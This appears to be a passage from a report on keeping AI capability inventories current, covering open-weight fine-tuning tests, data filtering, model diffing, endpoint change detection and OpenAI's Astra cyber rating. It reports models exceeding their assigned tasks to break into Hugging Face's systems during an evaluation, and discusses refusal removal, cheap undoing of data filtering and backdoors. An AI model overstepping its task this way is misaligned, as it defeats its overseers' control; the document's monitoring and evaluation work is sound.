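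The researchers trained one version of the model for biology, with a web browser, and another for cybersecurity, with a command line and a browser. They left out AI self-improvement because the model was not close to OpenAI's High threshold and they doubted that modest extra training would bring it much closer.

The main comparison was with o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company had rated below High. The biology tests also compared gpt-oss with three open-weight models, DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking, to see how much the release would add to what attackers could already download.

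| | Biology | Cybersecurity |
|---|---|---|
| Effect of the extra training | Substantial gains on many tests | A slight gain on professional-level challenges, within the margin of error |
| Compared with o3 | One point better on one of OpenAI's tests and worse on the rest; about equal on average on tests by the non-profit SecureBio | Equal or worse on every test |
| Compared with open-weight models | Generally the strongest, but often by a small margin | No comparison |

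The cyber training achieved little, partly because the original model never refused the cyber tasks, so there were no refusals to remove. The browser didn't help much either. The fine-tuned model didn't try to use it in 74% of cases, and browsing produced information that advanced the task only 4% of the time. Most failures came from general weaknesses, such as managing time badly or abandoning a promising approach too soon. In the simulated networks, no model completed any task without hints from the researchers.

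OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group reviewed the tests and concluded that the fine-tuned versions had not reached High in either domain, according to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025). The company decided to publish the weights partly because of these findings.

Wallace and colleagues could not rule out that a better-prepared attacker would get further. They used simple scaffolds and fairly small training sets, and the cyber set contained no previously unknown flaws in real software. They also didn't pre-train the model further on the hazardous documents that OpenAI had filtered out. Most of their tests were harmless substitutes for the steps of an attack.

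Wallace and colleagues also did not fine-tune the other open-weight models in their comparison, so they probably underestimated what attackers could already do and made the release look riskier than it was. But they warn that a series of releases could push open-weight models to High or Critical even if each is only a small step beyond the last. A developer that looks only at how much its own release adds would approve every step, so it also needs to compare the model with a fixed threshold, as OpenAI did.

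The cyber result in particular should not reassure anyone about newer open-weight models, because the 2025 model failed mostly because it was a poor agent, and agents have improved greatly since then. OpenAI's procedure is still useful, but developers have to repeat it for each new model.

### How Moonshot lowered an entry

Moonshot launched Kimi K3.1 Pro in October 2026. *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (Baptista, 2026) reports that the company removed cyber-related material from the training data and reinforcement learning tasks, but kept general programming. It wanted to avoid publishing weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability".

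Moonshot measured the effect with its own test, which uses recently disclosed flaws in software such as the Linux kernel. The model receives a program's source code, the finished program and a short hint, and has three attempts to make the program run code that the model chooses. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) gives Moonshot's figures for four models.

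| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, trained with the security material | 90.5% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81.0% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open model | 85.7% |

Post-training with the security material added 57.2 points to K3's score. Leaving that material out reduced the gain by 9.5 points, or about a sixth. The released model is still far better at hacking than its predecessor.

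Allowing three attempts at each task probably makes the reduction look smaller. If all the tasks were equally hard and the attempts were independent, the success rate per attempt would have fallen from about 54% to 43%. Real tasks vary in difficulty, so these figures are only a rough guide.

On this test, the cuts kept K3.1 Pro below the best rival open model, which the full version would have beaten. Moonshot also claims that its model remains behind closed models that have been public for at least three months. Independent tests broadly support this. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (December 2026) reports that K3.1 Pro and Mythos 5 did about equally well on three new simulated networks. Anthropic launched Mythos 5 in June, about five months before Moonshot published K3.1 Pro's weights. K3.1 Pro is the first open-weight model to reach this level. Neither model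 completed AISI's hardest network.

Moonshot's policy therefore limits how far its model advances the frontier, but does not keep the model's hacking ability low. Attackers can now download a model with roughly the cyber skills of a leading closed model from June, and Moonshot cannot monitor what they do with it.

An inventory should record both of Moonshot's scores for K3.1 Pro. The released weights scored 81%. The 90.5% is a rough indication of the score an outsider might reach by adding security material back, although a skilled team could do better and most people would do worse.

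### Whether the removal lasts

Unlike a model trained to refuse, a model that never saw the material has to learn it before anyone can misuse the model. An inventory needs to estimate how much time and money that learning takes.

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch. Their strongest filter removed every document containing two or more terms from a list related to biological threats, about 8% of the pre-training documents. They then tried to teach the filtered models the missing material by fine-tuning them on 305 million tokens of relevant scientific text. The models resisted up to 10,000 steps of this training, over ten times as many as models with safeguards added after pre-training. Filtering did not noticeably reduce the models' other abilities.

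Two later experiments, which used medical knowledge as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge, suggest that developers can make removal more durable. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) removed individual words and fragments from the training data instead of whole documents. The effect grew with model size. At 1.8 billion parameters, a model trained on unfiltered data would have needed only 1/7,000 of the training compute to match the filtered model on medical text, compared with about 1/30 when whole documents were filtered.

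*DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026) also filtered the data, but added training that suppressed the unwanted knowledge. With both, a one-billion-parameter model needed over 20 times as much fine-tuning text to catch up with an unfiltered model as it did with filtering alone.

These large ratios multiply a very small starting cost. Maiwald and colleagues estimate that someone with suitable text and the skill to use it could undo the filtering in *Deep Ignorance* with less than $100 of computing. In their own experiments, fine-tuning restored a filtered protein model with 3 billion parameters for $47 to $79. Even if a better defense multiplied a $50 cost by 20, an attacker would need only $1,000.

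Larger models take more computation to restore. The 3-billion-parameter protein model took about three to six times as much as the 650-million-parameter one. K3.1 Pro has nearly 3 trillion parameters, so the hardware needed to fine-tune it probably deters more amateurs than the missing data does, but it would not stop a well-funded group.

*Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (2026) raises the more general objection that a model may still learn a harmful dataset quickly even if its weights are proven to contain no information from it. The model may have learned related things elsewhere that make the missing material easy to pick up. This problem seems especially likely for hacking, which draws heavily on the ordinary programming skill that Moonshot kept. The released model's score of 81% suggests how much it can do with little specialised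 material.

A model may not need to relearn what the developer removed if the prompt supplies it. O'Brien and colleagues found that their filtered models could answer questions about dangerous biology when the prompt contained a passage with the answer. An additional safeguard made this harder, but no defence they tried withstood fine-tuning and supplied documents together. Testers who examine a filtered model without documents, a search tool or further training will therefore underestimate its capabilities.

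Filtering also requires a company that wants to sell the full capability to trusted customers to pre-train a separate model for each version. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (2026) describes GRAM, a method that avoids this by placing chosen abilities in parts of the model that the developer can remove. One training run produces versions with and without an ability, and the reduced versions perform much like models trained on filtered data. Each version would need its own entry in the inventory.

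### How to find a change

A developer that runs fine-tuning on its own servers can begin by screening the training data. O'Brien and colleagues built their filter for pre-training, but a similar one would suit customers' files. Simple software searches each document for listed terms, and a small language model examines only the documents that contain several of them. In their data, about 92% of documents didn't need the second step, and the language model used less than 1% as much computation as pre-training.

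Screening can identify a file full of exploits, but ordinary data can also change a model's capabilities. O'Brien and colleagues found that training on ordinary Wikipedia text quickly undid a safeguard meant to suppress knowledge of biological threats. A customer could therefore accidentally make a dangerous ability easier to reach. Moonshot's experience also shows that hacking skill can come from training on a broad mix of tasks.

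The next step is to run a short, fixed set of tests before and after the fine-tuning, with the same prompts, tools and token limits. The set should cover every dangerous domain, whatever the customer says the model is for, and include some general tasks that would reveal a lost ability. Staff can compare the results task by task, as they would for two versions of the developer's own model.

Staff also need a score from a low-refusal copy of the original model. Suppose the original solves 5% of a set of cyber tasks and its low-refusal copy solves 40%. If the fine-tuned version solves 41%, the training has probably just removed refusals. If it solves 62%, it has probably gained new ability. A score of 20% is ambiguous, because the model may have become worse at the tasks or may still be refusing half of them. Staff can tell which by reading its answers.

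A developer with many customers has to choose its trigger carefully. If customers made 1,000 harmless fine-tunes in a month, a trigger of one standard error on a single test would give staff about 160 false alarms to investigate. Retesting those models on fresh tasks would reduce the number to about 25.

If the rise persists, the developer carries out a full assessment and can keep the new version out of use until the assessment is complete. The model's starting score matters as well as the size of the rise, because a gain of 5 points could take a stronger model past a threshold that a small model could still be far below after gaining 20.

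None of these methods work for a private fine-tune of published weights, because the developer sees neither the training data nor the resulting model. The developer has to estimate the worst case before publishing the weights, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss.

### Comparing the inside of two models

A fixed set of tests can find only the changes its designers thought to look for. Model diffing is a way to search more widely. Researchers feed the same text to a base model and its fine-tuned version, then compare the models' activations, the numbers each layer computes as it processes the text.

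Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, using 33 fine-tunes of seven models with 1 billion to 32 billion parameters. The fine-tuning had taught the models false facts, bad advice, a secret word to hide or, in one case, a preference for cats. The model that preferred cats was fine-tuned only on sequences of numbers, so searching that data for suspicious words would have found nothing.

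The researchers ran 10,000 samples of unrelated web text through each pair of models and averaged the difference in activations over the first few tokens. They interpreted this difference in two ways. First, they converted it into the words it most resembled, such as "cake" and "culinary" for a model trained on false baking advice. Second, they added an exaggerated version of it to the fine-tuned model as it wrote, which pushed its answers towards the subject of its training.

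An AI agent was given these results and allowed to ask both models five questions, then tried to work out what the training had been for. It identified the broad aim for 91% of the fine-tunes. A similar agent without the diffing results did so for only 39%, even with 50 questions. On details, the first agent scored well for 30% of the fine-tunes and the second for 1%.

This experiment shows the subject of a model's training but doesn't measure the model's capabilities. A difference that points to virology could come from a fine-tune that made the model much better at virology, or from one that taught it nonsense about viruses. Diffing can't produce a score to compare with a threshold, but it can help staff decide which tests to run, for example when a customer describes a fine-tune as one thing and the activations suggest another.

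Diffing also works best on unusually narrow training. When Minder and colleagues mixed in as much unrelated text as fine-tuning text, the agents could no longer reliably identify the purpose of the fine-tuning. Broad training of the kind that turns a base model into a chatbot left little or no trace. A developer's own updates are usually broad, so diffing is likely to reveal more about customers' specialised versions than about those updates.

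*Diff Mining* (Kocher, West and colleagues, 2026) compares the models' outputs instead of their activations. At each position in a text, a model gives every possible next token a score, and the method looks for tokens whose scores fine-tuning has repeatedly raised. A model trained on baking may give "cake" a higher score even in a passage about something else, although the word is still too unlikely to appear in its answer. The method did better than that of Minder and colleagues at every mixture tested, including one with twice as much unrelated text as fine-tuning text. On models with planted biases, a single pass pointed to more than a third of the biases but missed most of them, so finding no changes is weak evidence that there are none.

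Researchers have begun to apply diffing to backdoors, which are hidden behaviours that appear only when a prompt contains a particular trigger. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) translates the difference in activations into its likely effect on the model's output. Backdoors are hard to find with a fixed set of tests, because the model would score the same before and after fine-tuning unless a test happened to contain the trigger.

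## Detecting changes in models already in use

Model diffing requires the weights of both versions, which most users never have. They send requests to a provider's servers under a model name such as "GPT-5". The provider can change the system that handles those requests without changing the name, and an inventory entry for the old version may then no longer apply.

### What can change behind a name

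*Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) studies undisclosed changes that materially affect how a system behaves. The provider may replace the weights with a further-trained version or quantise them to save money. It may edit the system prompt (standing instructions that it adds to every conversation), adjust a safety filter, add tools or allow less time for reasoning. It may also route requests between several models. A fault in the serving software can make answers worse without anyone intending a change.

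DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, has offered a model under the name "deepseek-chat" since May 2024. The model behind the name changed across ten documented releases in nineteen months. Customers who read DeepSeek's release notes could follow the changes, but a test score recorded only for "deepseek-chat" could refer to any of the ten releases.

All nine developers that Abraham and Bucknall examined offer dated or numbered versions of their models. Only two list which version each general name currently points to, and none gives outsiders a way to confirm that the model answering them is the one in its safety report. Anthropic came closest, because it reports testing the final released version of Claude Opus 4.7. However, some of its dangerous-capability scores are the highest that any of several internal versions achieved, including some without safeguards. This is a sensible way to look for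 the limit of a model's ability, but some of the scores therefore don't come from the version customers use.

There are better ways to identify a model version. Replicate, which hosts other developers' models, labels each version with a content hash, a code computed from the files that changes if they do. An evaluator who records the hash can request the same version months later.

### The dispute over GPT-4 in 2023

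The best-known early study of such changes is Chen, Zaharia and Zou's *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (2023). They compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5, the models behind ChatGPT at the time. In one test, they asked the models whether a number was prime and told them to think step by step. The first version of the study used 500 numbers, and Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time* reported that GPT-4's accuracy had fallen from 97.6% in March to 2.4% in June.

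All 500 numbers in the original test were prime. A reply, *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2023), tested the models on 500 non-prime (composite) numbers. The March version of GPT-4 nearly always answered "prime", and the June version nearly always answered "composite". Both versions usually skipped the divisions needed to check. The model's usual answer had changed, and this looked like a collapse in ability because every question in the original test had the same right answer.

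Chen and colleagues then added 500 composite numbers, and their October 2023 revision gives much less dramatic figures.

| Model and test | March 2023 | June 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, primes only (first version) | 97.6% | 2.4% |
| GPT-4, half primes and half composites | 84.0% | 51.1% |
| GPT-4, same numbers, no request to think step by step | 59.6% | 51.0% |
| GPT-3.5, half primes and half composites | 49.6% | 76.2% |

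The March version's score of 84% is weak evidence that it could recognise primes. Chen and colleagues drew their composites at random from the numbers between 1,000 and 20,000, and about two-thirds of these composites are even or end in 5. A rule that labels those numbers composite and all others prime would score about 84% on the revised test without checking for any other factors. The match doesn't prove that GPT-4 followed this rule, but the revised test can't rule it out. Narayanan and Kapoor had excluded numbers with small factors to prevent such shortcuts.

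Much of the fall came from a change in how GPT-4 responded to the prompt. Its answers averaged 638 characters in March, when it wrote out its reasoning, but only four in June, because it ignored the instruction to think step by step. In a second test, GPT-4 had to count the "happy" numbers in a given range. (A number is happy if repeatedly replacing it with the sum of its squared digits eventually gives 1.) Its accuracy fell from 83.6% to 35.2% with the step-by-step instruction, but rose slightly without it, from 27% to 32%.

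GPT-3.5's improvement also came partly from a change in format. In March it tended to write "No" first and then reason to the opposite conclusion, and the scoring counted the first answer. By June it gave its reasoning before its answer.

A test meant to detect changes needs questions that don't all have the same correct answer. Evaluators should look at which errors a model makes as well as how many. They also need to try more than one prompt before they record a loss of ability.

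Post-training can now add a great deal to a model's capabilities, as it did for Moonshot's Kimi models, so a change in behaviour may also be a sign of a change in capability. Narayanan and Kapoor's distinction between capability and behaviour still holds, but their assumption that capabilities stay largely the same after pre-training, while fine-tuning changes behaviour, is out of date.

### Three faults in Claude in 2025

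In August 2025, users began to complain that Claude's answers had got worse. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues*, published that September, traced the complaints to three faults in the software and servers that run its models.

The first fault began on 5 August and sent some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers set up for an upcoming version that could take in far longer texts. At first, about 0.8% of requests went to the wrong servers. On 29 August, a routine change in how Anthropic spread traffic among its servers made the fault more common, and in the worst hour, on 31 August, it affected 16% of Sonnet 4 requests. About 30% of users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, had at least one message go to the wrong type of server. Some had many misdirected messages, because follow-up requests tended to go to the same server as the initial request.

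Anthropic deployed a fix on 4 September. By 16 September, six weeks after the fault began, the fix had reached the company's own platforms and Google's cloud service, but not all of Amazon's.

The second fault lasted from 25 August to 2 September. A wrong setting occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that made no sense in context, so an answer in English might contain a Thai word. The third came from new code for choosing tokens, which exposed a bug that sometimes discarded the most probable one. An older workaround had hidden the bug until engineers removed it because they thought they had fixed the cause. Anthropic confirmed this fault in Claude Haiku 3.5 and reversed the change there on 4 September. It reversed the change for Opus 3 on 12 September, after users reported similar problems.

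Anthropic's evaluations missed the decline that users described, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes and may still complete the task. The company admitted that it had relied too heavily on noisy tests. Its privacy rules limited engineers' access to conversations that users had not reported, which made the faults harder to reproduce. Each fault had different symptoms on different platforms, so the complaints did not point to a single cause.

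The small share of requests affected would have made detection difficult even with a good test. If a misdirected request was 30 percentage points less likely to succeed, misdirecting 0.8% of requests would lower the average success rate by about a quarter of a point. At the peak of 16%, the rate would fall by less than 5 points. A paired comparison needs about 470 tasks to detect even a 6-point change reliably.

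Anthropic responded by developing tests that more reliably distinguish working set-ups from broken ones, and it committed to running quality tests continuously on the systems that serve customers. It added a check for unexpected characters and replaced the faulty token-selection method with an exact one. It also began building tools to investigate users' reports without exposing their conversations.

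### Later cases

A similar episode followed in spring 2026. According to Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, three product changes made Claude Code seem less capable.

| Change | In effect | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Lower default reasoning effort, to reduce delays | 4 March to 7 April | Users found the agent less intelligent |
| Software meant to clear old reasoning once after an idle hour cleared it at every turn | 26 March to 10 April | The agent became forgetful and repeated itself |
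| A system prompt instruction to write less | 16 to 20 April | A 3% drop on one evaluation |

None of these changes affected customers who reached the models directly through Anthropic's API, the interface that lets other software send requests to a model. An evaluator who tested Claude through the API would have found nothing wrong, even though Claude Code had become a worse agent for people using the same models. An inventory entry therefore has to identify the product as well as the model.

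Anthropic's tests again failed to reproduce the problems at first. Its staff were often using a different build of Claude Code from the public one, and two unrelated internal experiments made the memory bug harder to reproduce. The instruction to write less had passed several weeks of testing, and the 3% drop appeared only when staff ran a broader set of evaluations. Anthropic now runs a broad set of evaluations for every change to Claude Code's system prompt, and has promised to gradually release any change that might make the model less capable.

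Complaints don't always lead to such a clear explanation. After OpenAI investigated reports that its coding agent, Codex, had got worse, *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (Tibo, 2025) reported several smaller problems and gradual shifts in behaviour, some of which new features had encouraged, but no single large cause. In August 2026, users on OpenAI's forum wrote in *5.6 pro model has been automatically downgraded* that a smaller model, GPT-5.5 mini, was answering messages that ChatGPT labelled as GPT-5.6 Sol. A reply promised an investigation. These reports are a good reason to check the routing, but they do not establish what went wrong.

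### Comparing outputs from outside

Outsiders can look for changes by sending an endpoint the same prompts at regular intervals. The simplest way is to repeat a benchmark and watch the score, but this soon becomes expensive. The DailyBench project tested five models four times a day and stopped after 40 days because it cost $5 a day.

Repeated checks also produce false alarms. A test with a 5% false-alarm rate, run daily, would give about 18 a year on a model that never changed. *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (2026) uses a fixed set of prompts with a sequential test, which limits false alarms by keeping a running score of the evidence that the model has changed. The score starts at 1 and grows when new outputs fit a change better than no change. If the model hasn't changed, the chance that a properly designed score of this kind will ever reach 20 is at most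 5%, however often the tester checks.

A benchmark score also discards most of the information in a model's answers. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, instead compared the text itself. Their method is a two-sample test, which estimates whether two sets of outputs could have come from the same source. The tester collects several answers to each prompt from the old and new endpoints, then counts the positions at which two answers to the same prompt have the same token or character. The test statistic is:

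D = (average match between old answers) + (average match between new answers) − 2 × (average match between an old and a new answer)

If the model hasn't changed, the three averages should be about equal and D close to zero. Suppose two old answers match in 20 places on average, two new ones in 22, and an old and a new one in 15. Then D is 20 + 22 − 30 = 12. To find out whether chance could explain this, the tester shuffles the answers between the two groups many times and recalculates D each time. If the original D is larger than 95% of the shuffled values, the test detects a difference.

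With 25 prompts and about ten answers to each, the test had a median power of 77.4% against quantised models and watermarked models, whose text contains hidden statistical patterns. It was much weaker at detecting the mildest compression, from 32-bit to 16-bit numbers. It could also detect fine-tuning on code from the way a model continued Wikipedia articles, so the prompts need not match the subject of the training.

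Gao and colleagues then tested 31 commercial endpoints for four of Meta's open-weight Llama models in summer 2024. The outputs of 11 differed from those of the weights Meta had published. Each audit cost less than $1. (Together AI, which Liang co-founded, passed every test. The researchers disclosed this connection and said they had not shared the results with any provider before publication.)

Outsiders have no published weights for a closed model, so they have to compare its current outputs with earlier ones from the same endpoint. They can then detect a change since their first sample, but not whether that sample came from the version described in the system card. *Real Money, Fake Models*, a 2026 study of companies that resell access to well-known models, used Gao and colleagues' method as a second check. It warns that a pass does not certify that the reseller is serving the real model,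 because the method tests only the prompts in the sample.

### Tracking token probabilities

Some providers let customers see the probabilities that a model gives to the likeliest next tokens. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, found that this is enough to detect very small changes. They send a single letter, "x", and ask for one token in reply, together with the logarithms of the top probabilities. These vary a little between identical requests because of how servers group their work, so the tester repeats the request and averages the results. The statistic is:

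S = (1/n) × Σ |aᵢ − bᵢ|

Here aᵢ and bᵢ are the average log probabilities of token i in the earlier and later samples, and n is the number of tokens. If one token's probability falls from 50% to 45%, it contributes about 0.11 to the sum. Shuffling the samples again shows how large S would be by chance.

Only 23% of the endpoints that the team could reach on OpenRouter, a service that connects customers to many providers, returned these probabilities. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026), by a largely overlapping team, proposes B3IT, a method that needs only the model's output. It looks for prompts on which two tokens are almost exactly tied as the most likely output. Even with the model's randomness set to its minimum, such a prompt sometimes produces one token and sometimes the other. A tiny change in the weights often breaks the tie, and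 then only one token appears.

B3IT uses five such prompts and samples each three times. If the two tied tokens are equally likely, an unchanged model will give the same token all three times in a quarter of cases, so that result on one prompt is weak evidence of a change. The chance that it happens on all five is about one in a thousand.

The table gives the cost of checking one endpoint every hour for a year at OpenAI's prices for GPT-4.1. The detection score is the chance that the method rates a changed model as more different than an unchanged one, so a score of 0.5 is no better than guessing.

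| Method | Yearly cost | Detection score | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 algebra questions from a standard benchmark | $332 | 0.88 | Changes that leave the answers equally accurate |
| Model Equality Testing | $146 | 0.67 | Very small changes |
| Token probabilities | $0.14 | 0.92 | Changes that appear only after the first token |
| B3IT | $2.20 | 0.90 | Changes in models without usable ties |

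The first three results come from the 2025 study and the last from the 2026 one, which used more models. Model Equality Testing does worse here than in Gao and colleagues' own experiments, partly because the Chauvin team's benchmark includes many tiny changes, such as a single step of fine-tuning. All the test cases came from small models, with up to 9 billion parameters.

Both methods found apparent changes in commercial services. The 2025 study followed 189 endpoints for over four months and flagged 37 suspected changes, 34 of them in open-weight models. The researchers set a strict threshold but could not confirm most of the results. Two companies they contacted declined to give details, and two did not reply. B3IT flagged 8 of 53 endpoints over 23 days. Together AI's public change log confirmed one of these changes. The company had redirected requests for a 7-billion-parameter Mistral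 model to a different one with 14 billion.

These methods are least suited to some of the models that matter most for a capability inventory. B3IT depends on seeing the first token a model writes, which is impossible if the provider hides the model's reasoning, and the 2026 study monitored only cheap endpoints. Testing a model's factual knowledge works on more expensive models. In *KBF*, Fang, Feng and colleagues (2026) look for questions about obscure facts at the edge of a model's knowledge, including ones it repeatedly gets wrong in the same way. A different model will have a different pattern of right and wrong answers.

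KBF detected all 155 cases in which the researchers substituted another model, and gave no false alarms in 16 checks without a substitution. With so few checks, the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as 17%. In simulations, KBF detected 95% of substitutions that affected 15% of requests. Claude's routing fault affected close to that share of requests in its worst hour, but only 0.8% at first. An audit of GPT-6 Astra costs about $0.67 once the tester has built a reference, so a daily check would cost about $245 a year.

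Providers can also obstruct outside testing. In September 2025, OpenAI began requiring at least 16 tokens of output for GPT-4.1 requests made through OpenRouter, which made one-token checks impossible there. A provider could in theory recognise the test prompts and answer them from an old version. Abraham and Bucknall found that six of the nine developers they examined have terms of service that restrict, or could plausibly restrict, benchmarking. They propose legal protection for researchers who test in good faith.

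### What to do after an alarm

All these methods can detect differences, but none of them measures dangerous ability. In one case that the 2025 study flagged, the probabilities had stayed the same and only the text attached to the tokens had changed, probably because of a superficial change in the software that converts tokens to text. Gao and colleagues found that the size of a difference explained only about 39% of the variation in how much accuracy changed on a programming test.

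An alarm should lead to capability tests. The tester first repeats the check, to rule out chance or a temporary fault, and looks for an announced change. If the difference persists, the tester runs the same short set of before-and-after tests that a developer can use for fine-tunes. An outside tester has no copy of the model that rarely refuses, so refusals may hide a gain in capability.

At the rate found in the 2025 study, a tracker following 100 endpoints would need to investigate about 86 suspected changes a year. That number is manageable for light automated tests but far too high for full assessments.

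Developers know about their planned updates, but they also have reason to run these checks because changes can come from a fault, as at Anthropic, or from someone acting without permission. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues recount three incidents in 2025 in which an altered system prompt reached users of xAI's Grok on the social network X. xAI blamed two on rogue employees and one on a bad update.

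Abraham and Bucknall propose that a developer's duties depend on the kind of change. The developer would have to fully re-evaluate a model if its capability rose beyond a set threshold, update the documentation if its behaviour drifted measurably, and log within a fixed period any change to components such as the system prompt, filters, tools or routing. Their numerical thresholds are illustrative, and a developer could learn to keep a model's behaviour steady on the reference prompts while it changed elsewhere. But the proposal would cover changes that rules based on training computation miss.

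An inventory entry can also go out of date without triggering an alarm, because a better scaffold lets a model do more without changing its answers to the test prompts.

### What use reveals

Developers can learn about such gains by studying how people use their models, because users try far more tasks and methods than any evaluation team could. In both of Anthropic's episodes, user complaints revealed problems that its tests had missed, although the company took weeks to distinguish the early complaints from the usual ones.

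Bug reports are much better at revealing lost abilities than new ones. A programmer will complain if an agent becomes forgetful, but a criminal won't report that their attacks have started to work. To find dangerous gains in ability, a developer needs to look directly at how people use the model, which raises the privacy problem that slowed Anthropic's engineers.

One solution is to analyse conversations in bulk. A model summarises each conversation without names or other identifying details, software groups similar summaries, and staff see only groups that include many users. If the share of security-testing sessions that end in a working exploit rose from 10% to 25% within a month, staff would have reason to run their cyber tests again, even if the model had not changed. But a minimum group size hides rare uses. If staff see only groups of at least 50 users, they will not see five criminals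 using an unusually effective method.

Misuse investigations can fill part of this gap. When filters flag an account, investigators may read its records and reconstruct what the person asked for, which tools the model had and where it failed. This can reveal a method that evaluators never tried. But these cases are poor evidence of how often the method works, because investigators see only the people they catch, and a skilled attacker may have done the hardest parts without the model.

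Staff therefore have to turn the finding into a test before they can change a score. Suppose investigators discover that a group used the invented model Example-4 with a new scaffold to break into a hospital's network. Staff could build a similar network and test a low-refusal copy of the model against it with the same scaffold. If the success rate rose from the 31% in the sample entry to 55%, the model would cross the 50% alert threshold.

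Ordinary work can provide similar evidence. After Claude Code's memory bug got past human reviewers and automated checks, Anthropic gave the faulty code to two of its models. Opus 4.7 found the bug when it had all the relevant code, and Opus 4.6 did not. One bug is not enough to measure the difference between the models, but a collection of real bugs that earlier reviews missed would make a useful test.

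In July 2026, models went beyond their assigned tasks and broke into the working systems of another company, Hugging Face, during an internal evaluation rather than customer use. Scores on the assigned tasks would not have measured this ability. OpenAI later promised to revise its Preparedness Framework. Evaluators would still need repeated tests to establish how reliably a model could do the same again, because a single break-in doesn't give a success rate.

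## From a test result to a decision: OpenAI's Astra

Developers rarely have a reliable success rate for the attack they fear most, so they must decide what to do on partial evidence. OpenAI's cybersecurity decisions are unusually well documented because the company published its reasoning at several points as its models' rating rose from below High to Critical in less than a year.

### From 27% to High

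In August 2025, GPT-5 solved 27% of the capture-the-flag challenges that OpenAI used at the time. In November, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max solved 76%. Both figures come from OpenAI's *Strengthening cyber resilience as AI capabilities advance* (2025), a post of 10 December announcing that the company was planning and evaluating as though each new model could reach High. OpenAI had no test result showing the next model at that level, but the trend was steep and the company wanted safeguards in place before a model needed them.

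In February 2026, OpenAI released the first model that it "treated as" High in cybersecurity. That wording doesn't make clear whether tests had shown that the model reached High or OpenAI was only being cautious. GPT-5.6 Sol, the model before Astra, was also at the High level.

OpenAI has retired the capture-the-flag set because recent models solve nearly all of it. It has also retired CVE-Bench, another test it had used to identify High models. Astra's published results come from newer tests, so they can't be compared directly with GPT-5's 27%. The best available comparison is with GPT-5.6 Sol, which took many of the same tests.

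### Why a perfect score was not enough

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra met the Critical threshold. It had reached that conclusion the night before, after several days of internal tests and expert assessments. On 1 September, it announced that Astra met the threshold.

Astra got its perfect score on ExploitBench even at the lowest reasoning effort OpenAI tried. The benchmark contains 41 known flaws in V8, the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs the programs in web pages. For each flaw, the model receives a description and the code that fixed it, and has to write a working exploit.

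OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives two reasons to be careful with this score. A model gets full credit for a flaw if any of its five attempts succeeds completely. If all the flaws were equally hard and the attempts independent, a model that succeeded in 56% of attempts would have an even chance of a perfect score. The flaws were also old enough that Astra's training data could have included descriptions of them. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it was given, then recalled a different published flaw and used that instead.

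OpenAI therefore built a second version from 20 serious V8 flaws that became public after Astra's training data ended. Astra scored 39.0% on this version, still much better than GPT-5.6 Sol, and used far fewer tokens. This means leaked answers can't explain all of its advantage. With only 20 flaws, the standard error could be as large as 11 points, so the comparison with GPT-5.6 Sol is more useful than the score.

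Another new test, SRE-Bench, avoids leaks by using 19 programs written privately for it. The model has to work out what a program does without seeing its source code. Given four attempts at each task, Astra solved 99.2% of the tasks and GPT-5.6 Sol solved 68.7%.

None of these tests required Astra to discover a flaw, although OpenAI's Critical threshold can depend on finding unknown flaws in hardened systems (those with strong extra defences). While working on the 20 recent flaws, Astra also found and used two that were previously unknown. This is direct evidence that it can discover flaws, but the finds were unplanned, and two of them don't give a success rate. OpenAI's Sandbox Bench measures discovery more systematically. It has 22 targets, 21 of them with a previously unknown flaw. Astra broke into ten targets and GPT-5.6 Sol broke into one. The targets resemble software that OpenAI uses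 only as a first layer of defence, so success against them doesn't show that a model can defeat a hardened system.

OpenAI needed its expert-led assessments for that. Its security specialists gave Astra the source code of a widely used browser and the core of an operating system, and asked it to find and exploit new flaws in each. The specialists could supervise the model for safety and check its results, but could not offer ideas or steer it away from dead ends. Astra could search the web and run up to 64 copies of itself as assistants.

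Astra broke out of the browser's protections after 29 hours. The experts then found that this version lacked some of the defences in the official release, so they asked Astra to adapt its attack, which took another 12 hours. On the operating system, Astra went from an ordinary user's account to full control within 12 hours. OpenAI has reported the flaws to the software's maintainers and is withholding the products' names.

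Irregular's outside tests are harder to reconcile with the rating. In the FrontierCyber challenges, Astra found unknown flaws in browsers, mobile phones and cloud databases, but Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. Astra also failed all seven of the hardest challenges, which Irregular calls Elite. Irregular tested without access to the public internet, which may explain part of the difference. The two groups may also have meant different things by "hardened".

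OpenAI's definition refers to "many" hardened systems, and the company has described its own successes against two. Its conclusion that Astra could do the same elsewhere is reasonable, because browsers and operating systems are among the best-defended software in common use, but it rests on a small number of cases. OpenAI did not publish a score at which a model becomes Critical in cybersecurity, so even its firmer statement of 1 September was partly interpretation. AISI's later results on the Zero Energy range made the rating more credible, though they came from a simulated network with no active defenders.

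### What each step triggered

| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI announced or did | Consequences |
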